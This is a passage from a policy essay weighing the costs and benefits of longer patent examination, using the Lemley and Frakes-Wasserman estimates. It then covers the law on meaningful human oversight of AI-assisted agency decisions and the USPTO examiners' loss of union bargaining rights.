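Lemley supported this with a rough calculation. Doubling examination time from 18 hours to 36 would raise the yearly cost of obtaining patents by $1.52 billion, including lawyers' bills. He assumed that the office would then issue 10 percent fewer patents, saving $262 million of the $2.62 billion spent on litigation and licensing. For the same net expense, society could pay for more than a thousand extra hours of work on each litigated patent.

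Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, again used promotions and replaced the guesses with estimates from 3.9 million applications. After adjusting for differences between examiners and applications, they found that applications handled by GS-14 examiners ended up in lawsuits 78 percent more often than those handled by GS-7 examiners, who get about twice as much time.

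| If examination time doubled | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% (assumed) | 27% |
| Fall in litigation | 10% (assumed) | 44% |
| Yearly cost | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Yearly saving | $262 million | $904 million |

The $904 million consists of $491 million from fewer lawsuits, $112 million from fewer challenges at the patent office's appeal board and $301 million from lower legal bills for applicants. The saving on legal bills is the least certain. It assumes that better-prepared examiners would need fewer rounds of argument, and IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* notes that Frakes and Wasserman themselves heavily discounted that result. Without that saving, the total is $603 million, slightly less than the cost. A fifth of the estimated saving on legal bills would be enough to break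 even.

Legal bills also explain much of the disagreement with Lemley. Applying the 44 percent reduction to his figure for litigation and licensing gives a saving of $1.15 billion, still below his cost estimate of $1.52 billion. He assumed that longer examination would produce more rejections for lawyers to answer, while Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners with more time issued fewer office actions.

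Critics have questioned both the costs and the benefits in the newer calculation. A Jotwell reviewer wondered whether the office could hire enough good examiners and whether the $660 million cost estimate was too low, given that the office budgeted almost $3 billion a year for patents. The patent attorney Gene Quinn told IPWatchdog that examiners could not be expected to find what a challenger finds with a million dollars to spend. He is right, but Frakes and Wasserman's calculation requires only that extra time eliminate some invalid patents.

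Courts may leave bad patents in place because patent owners often have much more to gain from a lawsuit than their challengers do, according to an argument by Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges described in IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004). Defeating a bad patent also frees the challenger's competitors from it, so the challenger may prefer to pay for a licence. Neither calculation includes the higher prices that customers pay in the meantime. With that harm included, the case for more examination time looks stronger than the case against it, though the benefit of doubling that time remains uncertain.

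Rai (2019) argued in *Machine Learning at the Patent Office* that AI would be worth buying if it could deliver the same reduction in legal costs for less than $660 million a year. AI might also make lawsuits cheaper, which would shrink the savings from avoiding them, but Rai saw no reason for litigation costs to fall much faster than the costs of obtaining a patent. The argument depends on examiners using the tool to search better. If the office uses the saved time to process more applications instead, it may speed up decisions without reducing litigation costs.

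AI may also undermine Lemley's premise that most patents don't matter. *Patents' New Salience* argues that software now makes forgotten patents much easier to find and enforce. One of its examples is a $4,000 Amazon procedure that removes infringing products without considering whether the patent is valid. But if this doubled the cost of litigation and licensing, Lemley's saving would reach only $524 million, so the change alone would not reverse his conclusion.

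His reasoning applies poorly to asylum and benefits agencies, because a wrongful refusal affects the claimant immediately, while a bad patent may sit unused for twenty years. Those agencies can still use his point that checks should go where errors do the most harm.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects. An agency can't avoid the restriction by having an employee merely sign off on the output. Under official guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By analogy, a fraud score could count as the decision if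 adjudicators have no time to examine other evidence.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 likewise uses "meaningful human involvement" as a test. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, considers reviewers' workload relevant to that test. Its guidance warns against reviewers routinely applying the system's recommendation but doesn't set a number of cases per day.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include time for checking, but the Act doesn't explicitly require it. Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators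 agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as asylum and public benefits.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include patent examination. The Act also exempts some tools that only perform a preparatory task, and an agency might argue that summarizing a case is such a task. That argument is weaker if the official has no time to read anything but the summary.

A White House budget office memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, requires U.S. federal agencies to provide human oversight and adequate training for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. As with the European exemption, a tight quota could make a search aid a principal basis for decisions without any change to the software.

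None of these rules sets a minimum time per case. A fixed minimum would be easy to get around, since an examiner can leave one file open while working on another. But if the rules don't mention time at all, an agency can comply on paper by giving examiners an override button and a training course. Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight such policies call for.

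An auditor could test an agency's claim that officials check every summary by comparing the time a proper check takes with the time the quota allows. If a check takes 50 minutes and the quota leaves 25, officials cannot be checking every summary within their paid hours. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate compliance, so a regulator could ask for the quota, the measured checking time and the access logs, and order changes if they are inconsistent.

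American courts are less able to find out whether an examiner checked an AI tool's work. US administrative law expects agencies to give reasons for their decisions, and Duffy (2019) contrasts this ideal with rational ignorance in patent examination. But since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), courts have generally refused to question officials about how they reached a decision. A judge can reject an office action for poor reasoning, but may see nothing wrong if an AI tool drafted good reasons and the examiner signed them unread.

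### Bargaining over examination time

A staff union can challenge a target before it takes effect, when courts and auditors usually have nothing to review. The Patent Office Professional Association had represented US patent examiners since 1964. On 28 August 2025, President Trump issued an order removing the office's whole patents unit from federal collective bargaining (Patently-O, 2025).

Five weeks later, the office raised the production quota. According to the union's court motion, described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), the office had traditionally let the union bargain over the impact of changes to examiners' appraisal plans but ended the discussions because of the order. Examiners therefore lost their say over examination time just as the office was making AI search mandatory.

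The administration justified the order on national security grounds. The union replied that only 25 of nearly 9,000 examiners screen applications for security risks, that they spend little more than two minutes on each, and that the real motive was retaliation. The judge heard the case in December 2025 and suspended it to await rulings in related appeals. In February, a different appeals court sided with the administration over a similar order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Voids Order Restoring Federal Union Contracts* (2026). The union had won no relief by July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *National Weather Service Employees Organization v. Trump*. The wider dispute over the orders continued in September, according to Wagner's (2026) *FLRA ruling puts ball back in courts’ court on Trump’s union EOs*.

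Bargaining would probably not have stopped the higher quota, because federal law lets managers decide how much work to assign. But the union could have asked for the quota to be introduced gradually, or for time credit for the compulsory AI search. Bargaining rights can make a difference for staff who still have them. *Arbitrator Rules USPTO Violated Federal Labor Law by Eliminating Non-Patents Employee Telework* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an arbitrator found the office had broken labour law by ending telework for employees outside the patents unit without first bargaining over the effects.

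A union can protect checking time only imperfectly. Its members want manageable quotas, but they may use any extra time for something other than checks. They may also resist access logs and repeated searches that could count against them. An agency could offer more time per case in return for random full checks whose results stay out of individual ratings. At the US patent office, examiners no longer have a recognised union to negotiate such a deal. They can still complain to the Government Accountability Office, but it can only recommend that the patent office change its targets.
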